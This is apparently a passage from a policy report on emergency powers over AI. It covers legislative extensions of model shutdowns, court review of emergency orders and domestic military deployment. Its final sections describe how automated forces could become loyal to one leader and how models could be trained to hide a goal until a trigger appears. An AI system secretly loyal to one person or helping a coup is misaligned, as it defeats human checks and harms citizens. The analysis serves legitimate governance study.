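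Some legislatures will still fail to gather a quorum. Germany has a joint committee, with members from both houses, that acts for the full parliament when it cannot meet. An AI law could let a similar committee extend a shutdown for a week at a time. But if an emergency continued automatically whenever the legislature could not meet, a president would have a reason to keep it from meeting. The committee should therefore include enough opposition members to block an extension, and should have no power to extend a takeover.

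Legislators should vote on a specific order. A general vote to support an AI emergency is easy to pass, and it could approve a shutdown, a seizure and the use of drones all at once. The order should specify the model or data centre, what officials may do with it, who keeps access and when the order ends. Members could then vote to keep a dangerous model offline but refuse to let the government run it.

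The vote threshold could also depend on the type of measure. Ackerman distinguishes disaster relief, where speed matters and officials have little reason to treat the victims as enemies, from measures that divide friends from foes. Rationing computing power among hospitals after an outage resembles relief, so a simple majority should be enough to continue it. A simple majority should also be enough to continue a shutdown that applies to everyone, including the government, because a small minority should not be able to switch a dangerous model back on. A rising threshold makes sense for a takeover, or for a shutdown that exempts the government, because the people asking for the extension have something to gain from it. Congress could partly achieve this without raising constitutional questions. The Senate already needs 60 votes to end debate on an ordinary bill, so if a takeover power expired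 after a few weeks and had no fast track for renewal, continuing it would in practice require 60 senators.

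## Can courts stop an unlawful emergency order in time?

A company can challenge an emergency order in court the day it receives it, without needing the support of a majority of legislators. Judicial review, a court's examination of whether an official act is lawful, is therefore most valuable when the legislature is loyal to the president or unable to meet. American courts have struck down some very large emergency measures, but often only after the government had enforced them for weeks or months, which may be long enough for the government to achieve the purpose of an AI order.

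### What a judge can ask

A judge can ask whether an emergency exists, whether the law the government cites covers the measure, and whether the measure is proportionate, meaning no harsher than the danger requires.

Judges defer to the executive most on whether an emergency exists. That judgment depends on predictions and often on secret intelligence, and a judge who wrongly dismisses a danger may share the blame for deaths. Many statutes also leave the decision to the executive, and the National Emergencies Act gives a judge no test to apply.

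Courts defer least to the president on whether the law covers the measure. Judges interpret statutes every day, the text is public, and Congress can pass a new law if it dislikes their reading. A judge can also accept everything the president says about the danger and still rule that Congress never granted the power.

Proportionality falls between the two. A judge needs some facts, but can ask a fairly simple question, such as why officials switched off a whole model when disabling one feature would have been enough. India's Supreme Court applied proportionality to internet shutdowns in the Anuradha Bhasin case. Unless the order burdens a constitutional right, American judges more often ask whether an agency acted arbitrarily, a test the government can meet more easily.

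Courts can more easily review whether an emergency exists if legislators define "emergency". In the September 2026 case about a Michigan coal plant, the judges could reject the Energy Department's claim because they first worked out what "emergency" meant in the Federal Power Act.

### The steel mills, 1952

On 8 April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills, a few hours before a strike was due to begin. The order had no end date, and the companies' presidents stayed on as managers for the government.

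On 30 April, a federal judge blocked Truman's seizure of the steel mills, but the appeals court suspended the injunction the same day, so the government kept the mills. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman on 2 June, 55 days after his order, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). The majority did not have to decide how dangerous a strike would be, because no statute authorised the seizure and the president had no such power of his own. The Defense Production Act at the time allowed the government to take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them and called the procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming".

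Truman gave up the mills immediately. The workers walked out the same day and stayed out for nearly eight weeks, according to *Steel Seizure Case*, an encyclopedia entry. The government had told the trial judge that even a brief strike would endanger the nation. But on 10 June, Truman told Congress that the military should still be able to meet its most critical needs, though there would be too little steel left for the wider defence programme (Truman Library, 1952). The danger was therefore real, but less immediate than the judge had heard. Truman asked Congress for a law allowing a temporary seizure, and the Senate rejected it 47 to 32.

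### The removal of Japanese Americans, 1942

On 3 May 1942 the US Army ordered everyone of Japanese ancestry to leave an area of the West Coast within six days. Fred Korematsu, an American citizen, stayed in San Leandro, California, and a federal court convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction on 18 December 1944, more than two and a half years after the order. By then the government had sent about 120,000 people to camps.

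*Korematsu v. United States* (1944) shows that a demanding legal test achieves little if judges won't question the government's factual claims. The majority promised to apply "the most rigid scrutiny" to a restriction on a single racial group, but then accepted the military's claim that there had been no time to separate disloyal people from loyal ones. It also declined to judge the order with "the calm perspective of hindsight", and it avoided ruling on the camps by treating detention as a separate matter.

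The courts also had incomplete facts. By early 1943, War Department officials had privately recognised that military necessity could not justify excluding loyal people, but the exclusion continued until after the 1944 election. In 1983 Korematsu's lawyers showed that the government had suppressed or destroyed intelligence reports, and a federal judge overturned his conviction that November (National Archives, *Motion to Vacate Conviction and Dismiss Indictment of Fred T. Korematsu*). The reports kept from the courts included some from the FBI, according to the teaching site DocsTeach. Congress apologised in 1988 and awarded each survivor $20,000 in compensation (Library of Congress, 2022), but many of the people who had lost homes and businesses had died by then.

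A judge reviewing an emergency order on AI would need the equivalent of those missing reports. If the government's own testers rated Claude Fable 5's safeguards as highly as Anthropic reported, a judge should have seen their assessment before deciding whether to believe the Commerce Department.

### The tariffs, 2025

In 2025 President Trump declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, then used IEEPA, the law on foreign transactions, to tax imports. In April he announced the broadest of these tariffs, covering almost every trading partner, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Supreme Court Holds That IEEPA Does Not Authorize Tariffs*. Two lower courts ruled against them in May and August, but the tariffs stayed in force during the appeals. On 20 February 2026, more than ten months after the announcement, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that IEEPA does not authorise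 tariffs.

The decision in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) depended on whether a power to "regulate" imports includes a power to tax them. The Court did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues added that a president needs clear authorisation from Congress for a power of such economic and political importance, even under an emergency statute. That broader point lacked a majority because three other justices thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case.

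An AI company such as Anthropic could still use the ruling to argue that Congress would have said so clearly if it had wanted the word "export" to cover a foreigner's conversation with a chatbot. But the ruling is less helpful against a direct ban under IEEPA, because that statute expressly lets the president "prohibit" certain foreign transactions. The Regulatory Review's *Trade Regulation by Emergency* (2026) called the holding "narrow, but significant".

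By the time of the ruling, importers had paid the tariffs for most of a year, and the court did not explain how they would get their money back. Refunds could repay importers, but not customers who had paid higher prices or firms that had already closed. The challengers had at least forced Trump to use a more limited power. He quickly imposed a new tariff under a different trade law, which caps such tariffs at 15 percent and ends them after 150 days unless Congress extends them.

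| Order | Issued | Final court ruling | Time in between | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel seizure | 8 April 1952 | 2 June 1952: unlawful | 55 days | Truman returned the mills immediately |
| Exclusion of Japanese Americans | 3 May 1942 | 18 December 1944: upheld | 960 days | Conviction overturned in 1983; compensation law in 1988 |
| Broadest IEEPA tariffs | April 2025 | 20 February 2026: unlawful | More than 10 months | Tariffs ended; some losses permanent |
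| Restrictions on Anthropic's models | 12 June 2026 | None | Lifted after 18 days | Government withdrew the order |

The steel companies and the importers both won in the lower courts but got no relief until the Supreme Court had ruled. Neither group obtained lasting interim relief, a court order that suspends an official act while the case is decided.

A few famous cases could give a misleading picture of how courts behave. In 2005 Lee Epstein, Daniel Ho, Gary King and Jeffrey Segal published a statistical study of six decades of Supreme Court civil liberties decisions. They found that during wars and other security crises the justices were much more likely to rule against the person claiming a right, but only in cases unrelated to the crisis. They suggest this is because in war cases the justices stop weighing liberty against security and instead check whether the president and Congress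 followed the proper process. That explanation fits the steel and tariff rulings well. The study did not measure how long the cases took.

### How fast can a court act?

A court can act within days if the procedure allows it. On 27 January 2017 President Trump barred people from seven mainly Muslim countries from entering the United States. A judge in New York stopped deportations the next day, and a judge in Seattle suspended most of the ban nationwide a week after Trump signed it. But the order was public, and travellers stuck at airports could show an obvious injury. The Supreme Court upheld a later version in 2018, deferring heavily to the president on national security.

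France has an urgent procedure in which an administrative judge is supposed to rule within 48 hours if an official act seriously and clearly violates a fundamental freedom. In early May 2020, two civil liberties groups used this procedure to challenge the Paris police, who were flying camera drones to enforce the Covid-19 lockdown. The first judge refused to intervene, but on 18 May, about two weeks after the groups sued, France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ordered the flights to stop. It found that the police lacked the legal framework required for handling personal data. The police went on using drones at demonstrations, and the court ruled against them again that December.

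A court that rules quickly may still accept the government's case. During France's 2015 state of emergency, the Conseil d'État also ruled quickly on the house arrest of climate activists but refused to release them. The decision came on 11 December, a day before the house arrests were due to end.

### The 45-day bar

A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could last 45 days, and courts could not review or suspend it during that time. The June restrictions on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days, so a bar of this length would have covered them entirely. It would also have prevented an injunction like the one the steel companies won on day 22.

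Under the bill, a company would have 10 days to ask for a hearing inside the department, and the Secretary would have another 30 days to decide. A company that applied on the last day might wait until day 40 for an answer. If the Secretary then issued a final order on day 45 and the company sued immediately, the judge would have 10 days to set a timetable. The first court hearing might therefore come about two months after the shutdown.

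A larger gap in the bill is that a court can examine a provisional order only after the Secretary has issued a final one. If the Secretary suspends a model for 44 days and then withdraws the order, no court can ever decide whether the department had good grounds. An official who wanted to disable a model during an election campaign would have no reason to issue a final order. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) omits this restriction and mentions only that a court in Washington has exclusive power to review orders.

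The exception for constitutional claims may not cover all of them. It applies to claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the act, is unconstitutional. A company that accepted the law but believed the Secretary was punishing it for criticising the government would be making a different claim. Judges are reluctant to read a statute as blocking every constitutional claim, so they might hear the case anyway, but the company could spend weeks arguing about whether they should.

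### Is the bar justified?

One argument for the bar is that wrongly lifting a shutdown order can do more lasting harm than wrongly leaving it in place. Suppose a model can help a terrorist make a pathogen, and a judge with two days to read the evidence puts the model back online. A higher court can reverse the judge a week later, but it cannot take the instructions back from anyone who copied them. A mistaken shutdown costs money and disrupts work, but that damage is usually easier to repair.

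Litigation could also reveal dangerous information. A company can't properly contest a claim about a jailbreak without discussing how the jailbreak works, and a careless court filing might teach the method to thousands of people. Some of the evidence may come from spies. In the first days of a crisis, the engineers a judge would want to question may also be trying to contain it.

Congress has limited the courts in this way before. During the Second World War, it routed challenges to price controls through a special Emergency Court of Appeals and banned temporary injunctions against the controls. The Supreme Court upheld the system in 1944, in *Yakus v. United States*. A landlord or butcher under price controls could usually stay in business, but a company whose main model is suspended may lose its customers to a rival within a month.

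Ordinary procedure also seems to mostly handle the problem that the bar is meant to solve. An order stays in force during a lawsuit unless a judge suspends it, and judges already defer to the government on danger. If one judge makes a bad mistake, an appeals court can correct it within hours, as happened with the steel mills. The remaining risk is that a dangerous model comes back online for part of a day. Congress could prevent that by requiring a 48-hour wait before any judge's decision to lift a shutdown takes effect, so that the government has time to appeal.

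Without the prospect of review, officials also have less reason to gather evidence before they act. A Secretary who expects a judge to read the file within a week will probably ask the technical staff harder questions before issuing an order. A company facing 45 days offline with no access to a court may accept lasting conditions that no judge would have imposed, just to get its product back online.

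Secrecy and speed are good reasons to design a special kind of review, but they don't justify having none for 45 days.

### What the surveillance court shows about secret review

Judges can handle secret evidence quickly, as the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court shows. Congress created the court, which works in secret, in 1978 to approve wiretaps on suspected spies. Its members are ordinary federal judges who serve part time. In an emergency the attorney general can start surveillance without their approval, but must apply for it within seven days.

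From 1979 to 2012, the judges of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approved more than 33,000 government applications and refused about a dozen. The judges were less compliant than those figures suggest, because the government often changes or withdraws an application after the court's staff raise questions. In 2013 the presiding judge reported that about a quarter of applications over a three-month period had changed substantially during review.

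The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's most serious known mistake was on a question of law, where judges are supposed to be strongest. In 2006 the secret court approved the National Security Agency's phone-records programme under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, and it renewed the approval about every 90 days, with only the government's lawyers taking part. After Snowden's disclosures, civil liberties lawyers challenged the programme in the ordinary courts. In May 2015, nine years after the first approval, the first appeals court to hear both sides held that section 215 had never authorised the programme.

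The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has also missed errors of fact. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors and omissions in the FBI's four applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The judges had approved all four applications, and could not easily have caught the errors because nobody present had any reason to look for them.

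Congress changed the rules in 2015 so that the court would normally appoint an outside lawyer or technical expert when a case raised an important new legal question. In 2018 such lawyers argued that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages were inadequate, and the court agreed. This suggests that the one-sided hearings were a bigger problem than the secrecy, though one case doesn't prove that the reform works.

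### Better ways to review an AI order

An AI law could copy the surveillance court's seven-day rule. The Secretary would switch off the model first, then send the order and the evidence to a court within three days, and the judge would rule by day seven. If the Secretary missed the filing deadline, the order would lapse. Under this rule, a court would have ruled on the June restrictions by 19 June, 11 days before the government lifted them.

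Review should be automatic because a company may be afraid to sue a department it relies on for export licences, or may hope that quiet negotiation will end sooner than a lawsuit. In the first week, the judge could check only whether the statute covers the order, whether real evidence supports it, and whether an obviously narrower measure would be enough. A full hearing could follow within a month.

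The judge could also narrow the order while the case is pending. For example, the judge could restore access for hospitals, or keep a dangerous feature off while the rest of the model runs. If the government has taken over the machines, the judge could let it run them but forbid it to copy the weights. That ban would have to come within a day or two, before anyone had made a copy.

A specialised court, like a legislature, could have its own engineers with security clearances. In the Fable 5 dispute, an independent expert who had the prompts might have found out within days whether rival models could produce the same exploit. But few people have the necessary skills, and many of them have worked for an AI company or own shares in one. The court would need to choose its experts before a crisis, publish their interests, and use at least two on each case. Judges on a small specialised court may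 also get used to trusting the officials they see every month, so ordinary judges should take turns serving on it, and a regular appeals court should hear appeals from its rulings.

The developer would be in a better position than the target of a wiretap, who usually doesn't know the case exists. It could attend most of the hearing and explain how its model works. For evidence the developer isn't allowed to see, the court could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the developer's side. Britain has used such "special advocates" since the late 1990s, mainly in deportation and terrorism cases. Their main handicap is that they generally can't discuss the secret evidence with the client, so they may miss an innocent explanation that the client could have given. An AI court could reduce this problem by giving clearances to a few of the developer's engineers in advance.

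The FRONTIER Act deals with secret evidence more simply. At the department's hearing, the Secretary must give the company all the information behind the order, and the bill has no exception for classified material. This is very fair to the company, but a Secretary with sensitive intelligence might refuse to disclose it or base the order on weaker public evidence.

### Users and compensation

Under the FRONTIER Act, only the developer can request a hearing or apply to have an order lifted. Customers may have more reason to fight, especially if the developer is negotiating a settlement that serves its own interests. A hospital that has lost a tool it relies on can show the concrete injury that American courts require. To avoid thousands of separate lawsuits, the law could let users file statements in the automatic review and choose a few representatives to speak for them.

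Users may also be unable to get a ruling on a short order, because courts usually drop a case once the disputed measure has ended. Legion LegalTech, the customer that sued over the June restrictions, gave up its case after access returned. Judges can make an exception for measures that are too brief to review and likely to affect the same person again. Commerce Secretary Lutnick had reserved the right to reimpose the controls, which would have helped Legion argue for that exception. A statute could require a ruling on every emergency order, even after it ends, so that review wouldn't depend on the exception. A late ruling wouldn't help the customers who had lost access, but it would clarify what officials may do next time.

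Compensation can make up for some of the harm that courts are too slow to prevent, but American law provides it unevenly. In the steel case, the government argued that the companies didn't need an injunction because they could claim money later. The Supreme Court replied that earlier cases made it doubtful that owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure, and that the damage would be hard to measure. When the government takes control of a business lawfully, the owner has a stronger claim. In 1951 the Court awarded compensation to a coal company whose mine the government had run during the war. But in 1958 it refused to compensate the owners of gold mines that the government had ordered to close, because officials had never taken possession of the mines.

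A court following those cases would probably make the government pay for taking over a data centre but not for ordering a shutdown. That gives officials a financial reason to avoid takeovers, but a wrongly suspended company would get nothing unless Congress provides for payment. Paying for every shutdown would be a mistake, since a company shouldn't profit from releasing a dangerous model. Congress could limit payment to orders that a court finds unlawful, and include customers' direct costs, such as the price of an emergency replacement. The amounts could be large enough to make an honest Secretary hesitate in a real crisis, so the money should come from the Treasury rather than the official or department responsible.

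## What limits the use of armed forces at home?

American law makes it a crime to use soldiers as police, but it lets the president make exceptions, mostly on his own judgement. In 2025 President Trump sent troops to several cities, usually under a little-used law on the National Guard, and the courts have largely ruled against him. They have not yet had to decide how far he could go under the Insurrection Act, which gives him much stronger powers.

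### The ban on military policing

A posse comitatus was a group of local men whom a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 bars the military from that role. The U.S. Code's *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021) sets a fine or up to two years in prison for anyone who wilfully uses "any part" of those services to "execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorises it.

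The act also doesn't cover most of the National Guard's work. Each state's governor normally commands its Guard, which consists mainly of part-time soldiers. According to an Oregon Legislature briefing, the act does not apply to Guard members while they remain under state command, so a governor can use them to help the police if state law allows it. If the president takes command of a state's Guard, which lawyers call federalising it, the ban applies to those troops too.

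Presidents also claim that the Constitution itself lets them use regular troops to protect federal staff and buildings. The executive branch has long argued that guarding a building is not "executing the laws". Trump sent about 700 Marines to Los Angeles on this basis in June 2025.

### The Insurrection Act

The main exception to the ban is the Insurrection Act, a set of laws that Congress passed between 1792 and 1871. According to the U.S. Code's *Insurrection* (2021), the president can use the armed forces or take command of the Guard if:

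- a state's legislature asks for help against an insurrection, or its governor does if the legislature can't meet;
- he "considers" that a rebellion, or "unlawful obstructions, combinations, or assemblages", make it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts;
- violence or a conspiracy deprives a group of people of constitutional rights that their state can't or won't protect;
- violence or a conspiracy obstructs federal law.

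Read literally, the last of these could cover two people who agree to block a federal officer's car. The president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to go home, but he needs the state's consent only if he is relying on its request for help. He doesn't need approval from Congress, and the act sets no end date for a deployment. President Eisenhower's 1957 order to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas, called up the Guard "for an indefinite period".

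The original 1792 law was stricter. Before the president could call up the militia to enforce federal law, a federal judge had to certify that a disturbance was too powerful for the courts and marshals. George Washington obtained such a certificate in 1794 before he marched against tax protesters in Pennsylvania. If Congress was not in session, the president could keep the militia in service only until 30 days after the next session began. Congress removed the judge's role in 1795 and the time limit later.

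Congress widened the act in 2006, after Hurricane Katrina, to cover natural disasters and terrorist attacks. The new version required the president to notify Congress while he was using the power. All 50 governors opposed the change, and Congress reversed it in January 2008, which also removed the duty to notify.

George H. W. Bush was the last president to invoke the Insurrection Act, during the Los Angeles riots of 1992, at the request of California's governor. Trump appears not to have invoked it as of December 2026. None of his deployments relied on it, and *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (Braver, 2026) still treated its use as a question for the future as of 9 November.

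### The law Trump used instead

Section 12406 of the military code lets the president federalise the Guard if there is an invasion, a rebellion, or the danger of either, or if he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law. The U.S. Code's *National Guard Members in Federal Service* (2024) requires orders to go out "through the governors" but doesn't specify whether a governor can refuse. The president may decide how long the troops will serve, limited only by the end of each member's enlistment or commission.

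| City | Troops ordered | Legal basis | Result in court | Length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 4,000 California Guard members and about 700 Marines, June 2025 | Section 12406 for the Guard; protective power for the Marines | Appeals court allowed the Guard deployment in June 2025, then ruled against it in October 2026 | About six months |
| Portland | 200 Oregon Guard members, September 2025 | Section 12406 | Trial judge blocked it | Almost none reached the streets |
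| Chicago | 300 Illinois Guard members, plus others from Texas, October 2025 | Section 12406 | Supreme Court left a block in place in December 2025 | A few days on duty at most |
| Washington, D.C. | About 800 local Guard members in August 2025; nearly 5,000 troops at the peak in summer 2026 | President's command of the local Guard; help from other states | Trial judge ruled it unlawful; appeal pending | Still there in November 2026 |

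Trump also had troops in Memphis and New Orleans, where Republican governors supported the deployments and kept command of their Guard. That avoided the main legal dispute in the other states, which was whether a president could take command of the Guard from a governor.

### How the courts ruled

California sued over the Los Angeles deployment within days, and Judge Charles Breyer ruled on 12 June 2025 that it did not meet the conditions of section 12406. A week later the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, suspended his order, holding that courts should show great deference to the president's view of the facts. The administration extended the original 60-day call-up for a smaller force. In September Breyer also found that troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up perimeters, blocking traffic and controlling crowds, and the appeals court put that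 ruling on hold too.

The same deference helped the government in Portland. In October 2025 an appeals panel suspended a judge's order against the deployment, relying partly on figures that the Justice Department later admitted were false, according to the Los Angeles Times' *9th Circuit blocks path for Trump to again deploy national guard* (2026). The full court set the panel's decision aside eight days later.

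The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court first, as *Trump v. Illinois* (2025). The government argued that "regular forces" in section 12406 meant civilian officers, such as immigration agents, but the majority concluded that the phrase probably meant the regular military. On that reading, a president can be "unable" to enforce the law with the military only if he may legally use it for that purpose, and the Posse Comitatus Act normally forbids this. He would therefore need an exception, such as the Insurrection Act, before he could use section 12406, and Trump had not invoked one.

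The government also argued that the president could send troops to protect federal property without a statute authorizing it, but maintained that such protection wasn't "executing the laws". The majority replied that, if so, protecting property could hardly count as executing the laws under section 12406.

This ruling makes section 12406 much less useful as a way round the Insurrection Act. It may also lead presidents to use regular soldiers instead of the Guard, a harsher step that Justice Brett Kavanaugh warned of when he agreed with the result on narrower grounds. The majority expressly left open whether courts can review the president's findings under section 12406 "or any other statute", so it didn't settle how closely a judge could examine a claim of insurrection.

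In Illinois, the lower courts let Trump keep National Guard troops under federal command but barred him from deploying them. The bar on deployment began on 9 October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Rejects Trump Use of National Guard in Chicago* (2025). For the 75 days until the Supreme Court ruled, the troops were therefore of little use to either the president or the governor. At the end of December, Trump announced that he was withdrawing the Guard from Los Angeles, Chicago and Portland.

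The Ninth Circuit returned to the Los Angeles case on 23 October 2026 and ruled two to one against Trump. His lawyers had claimed there was a rebellion. The majority defined a rebellion as a violent, armed, organised and open uprising against the government as a whole, and found the claim was not within "a range of honest judgment". Fox LA's *Trump's National Guard deployment to LA was unlawful, court rules* reports that Judge Mark Bennett dissented because the administration had wanted to drop its appeal. California's attorney general suspected the government was trying to avoid a ruling so that it could use the same law again.

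Legal scholars disagree about how much the October decision strengthens the courts. Somin (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles*, welcomed it for giving the president only limited deference. Braver agreed with the result but objected that the judges still called their approach "highly deferential". He argues that the history of these laws supports closer review. The 1792 requirement for a judge's certificate is good evidence for his view, although its removal three years later can be cited against it.

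### Washington, where the troops stayed

Washington, D.C., has no governor, and the president always commands its National Guard. In November 2025 Judge Jia Cobb ruled the deployment there unlawful, finding that Trump could not use the troops for general crime-fighting without a request from the city's authorities. An appeals court let the troops stay while it considered the case. It heard arguments on 14 October 2026 and had not ruled by early November.

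Glenn reports in *Pete Hegseth Expands National Guard's D.C. Deployment* that the Pentagon has extended the Guard's mission in Washington to 20 January 2029, the last day of Trump's term. About 2,950 troops remained in November, roughly two-thirds of them from southern states. A 29 October memo allowed them to use Humvees, marked police cars and boats to support drug raids, but not to chase or arrest suspects.

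On 11 August 2025, the day he announced the Guard deployment in Washington, Trump also took control of the city's police, under a law that limits such control to 30 days unless Congress extends it. Congress did not, and his control ended that September. The Guard deployment had no such limit, so it could continue without a vote, and it may last more than three years. The comparison is imperfect, because the mayor had promised to keep cooperating with federal officers, so Trump lost little when his control of the police lapsed.

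### Proposals to reform the Insurrection Act

In April 2024 a bipartisan group convened by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, proposed removing vague words such as "assemblages" from the Insurrection Act. Under the proposal, the president could send troops only if violence overwhelmed the civilian authorities. He would have to consult the governor first and report to Congress within 24 hours. The deployment could last no more than 30 days unless Congress renewed it.

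Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a stricter bill in June 2025. It would also narrow the triggers and require consultation with Congress, but the president's authority would lapse after about a week unless both chambers approved it. The bill would give people and governments harmed by an unlawful deployment an explicit right to sue, which would help address whether courts can review deployments, a question the Supreme Court left open.

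Neither proposal would do much about a deployment like the one in Washington, which doesn't depend on the Insurrection Act. A complete reform would need to apply the same time limit to section 12406, the president's claimed protective power and his command of the D.C. National Guard. Otherwise, a president could switch to one of these powers when his time under the Act ran out.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which makes a vote on reform more likely, but Trump could veto a bill that limited his powers. Congress might attach the reform to the annual defence bill, which is harder for a president to reject. It used defence bills to make both the 2006 expansion and the 2008 reversal.

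### The case for leaving presidents discretion

Kavanaugh gave the example of a mob that gathers outside a federal courthouse in Philadelphia and threatens to burn it down with the judges inside. The police are outnumbered and regular soldiers can't arrive in time. The president would need the nearest Guard units immediately, but under the majority's reading he probably couldn't use section 12406 to call them up.

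The argument is reasonable against a narrow trigger but weak against a time limit, because both reform proposals would let the president act first. He could also invoke the Insurrection Act that afternoon, since the ruling didn't address that power, as Kavanaugh acknowledged.

Justice Samuel Alito showed in his dissent how a strict trigger can become unworkable. The trial judge in Chicago had read "unable" to mean literally incapable. Alito wrote that under that reading, if "regular forces" meant civilian officers, a president might have to move every FBI agent and postal inspector in the country to Illinois before calling the Guard. Congress could avoid this by requiring only that the officers who can reach the scene in time are too few to stop the violence.

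Little Rock is a harder case for reformers. In September 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a high school, in defiance of a federal court. President Eisenhower took command of the Guard and sent in paratroopers, and some troops remained for the whole school year. If he had needed the governor's consent, he could not have deployed them. If he had needed a vote in Congress after 30 days, southern senators could have blocked it with a filibuster. Weeks earlier, Strom Thurmond of South Carolina had used that tactic against a civil rights bill, speaking for more than 24 hours.

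Congress could deal with this by exempting deployments that enforce a specific court order and letting the court decide when the troops are no longer needed. That exception would be difficult for a president to abuse because he can't write the court order himself. But the exception wouldn't apply if a governor ignored racial violence before anyone had gone to court, so the reform would still limit the president's ability to respond in that case.

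### Germany's stricter rule

Apart from defence, Germany's government may use the armed forces only where the constitution, the Basic Law, expressly allows it, so an ordinary statute can't create a new exception. Parliament added the main rules on domestic use in 1968, after long arguments about how emergency powers had helped destroy the Weimar Republic.

Soldiers can help after a natural disaster or very serious accident. They can also support the police against organised, armed insurgents, but only if the existence or democratic order of the country or one of its states is in imminent danger and the police are not enough. The government must stop using troops against insurgents if either chamber of parliament demands it. An American president can veto the equivalent demand from Congress.

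The Federal Constitutional Court has enforced these limits. In 2006 it struck down a law allowing the air force to shoot down hijacked passenger planes. In 2012 it allowed the use of military weapons at home in a disaster of catastrophic proportions, but ruled that danger from a crowd of demonstrators could never qualify. In 2013 it held that the whole cabinet, not the defence minister alone, must decide on a deployment that crosses state borders, even when time is short.

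That last rule could do harm in an attack that lasts minutes. No German government has used the power against armed insurgents, so the system is untested in the hardest case. Still, Trump's 2025 deployments would very likely have been illegal under German law, because protests against immigration raids don't threaten the existence of the state.

### Do these laws apply to machines?

Congress wrote most of these laws with human soldiers in mind, and no court has decided how they apply to autonomous drones or robots.

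The Posse Comitatus Act probably covers the military's own machines. A drone that belongs to the Army is "part" of the Army in the ordinary sense, and the person using it would be the offender. But the act covers only the services it names, so if the Department of Homeland Security bought the same drone, or hired a company to operate it, the ban would probably not apply. Congress has updated the list before, adding the Air Force in 1956 and the Navy, Marine Corps and Space Force in 2021.

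A related law is less certain to apply. It requires the Defense Department to stop "members" of the armed forces from taking a direct part in searches, seizures and arrests. A soldier who steers a robot into a house is clearly taking part in a search. If the robot chooses the house itself, following a general instruction to look for weapons, the government could argue that no member took a direct part in the search.

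Section 12406 lets the president call up "members and units" of the Guard. A unit would normally bring its equipment, but the text doesn't say whether the president could take a state's drones without their crews. The limit on length of service also wouldn't restrict the use of drones, since they don't enlist. A president with enough machines in the regular military might not need the Guard.

The states could also lose a constitutional argument. The Constitution gives Congress the power to provide for "calling forth the Militia", as the Ninth Circuit (2025) noted in the Portland case, and the October ruling held that Trump had encroached on that power by taking California's Guard. Federal law defines the militia as people, mainly able-bodied men aged 17 to 44 and members of the Guard. A president who sent federal robots into Los Angeles would not be calling forth any militia, so California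 would need other arguments.

By contrast, part of the Insurrection Act lets the president suppress violence with the militia, the armed forces, or "any other means". Those words could easily include machines, perhaps even a private company's. A judge might read them as covering only things similar to soldiers, but the president could use the machines while the case went on. Congress could remove much of the doubt by stating that every limit on troops also applies to automated systems doing the same work, whichever agency owns them.

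Even a clearly worded law would depend on people following it. Prosecutors have hardly ever used the Posse Comitatus Act. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018), the act has its greatest effect through the armed forces' own compliance, since officers have long avoided civilian work they believe it forbids. A machine would not avoid such work unless its designers built in an equivalent restraint.

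## What changes when security forces are automated?

A president who orders troops into a city depends on generals to relay the order, drivers and pilots to move the troops, and soldiers to act when they arrive. Anyone in that chain can refuse, delay or tell somebody outside it. If drones and robots did the same work, the president would need far fewer people to cooperate.

South Korea's martial law in December 2024 failed partly because officers did not fully cooperate. The head of the army's special forces testified that President Yoon phoned him with an order to break down the doors and drag the legislators out, and that he did not pass it on. A colonel told reinforcements headed for the National Assembly to stop before they crossed a bridge. Days later, the deputy head of the intelligence service told legislators about a list of politicians to arrest, which strengthened the case for removing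 Yoon. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that the commanders' refusals probably prevented a greater catastrophe, and that AI systems without constraints, or with personal loyalty to a leader, could remove this check.

### How automated forces could become loyal to one person

The Forethought study of AI-enabled coups describes how military AI could come to obey a head of state without anyone setting out to build a private army. A head of state is usually the formal commander of the armed forces, so he has a respectable reason to want military AI to obey him. Designers may also struggle to write a better rule than obedience. Today's military systems follow instructions, and their human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Without an operator, the machine would sometimes have to refuse an order that a general insisted was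 lawful. Many officers would not trust software with that judgement and might ask the designers to leave out the ability to refuse.

An emergency makes it more likely that a government could end up with an automated force that would carry out a coup if the right person ordered it, even though nobody designed it for that purpose. A government that fears losing a war, or is dealing with a pandemic, may deploy AI under emergency powers with little outside scrutiny.

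Training the machines to obey the law might not be enough. Designers who did not trust the machines to interpret the spirit of the law might train them to follow its letter. A leader with sole access to very capable AI advisers could then search for a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. He could also give the machines false information. A soldier outside a parliament has probably seen the news and recognises some of the people inside, but a robot may have only the information its operators have given it.

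The system could also be secretly loyal to someone outside the government, such as an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have trained models to hide a goal until a particular trigger appears, though Forethought describes the deception achieved so far as basic and easy to discover. Someone with much better hacking tools than the military's defenders could instead take over the machines. That would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of them, because they might share the same flaws.

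### How strong a check is human refusal?

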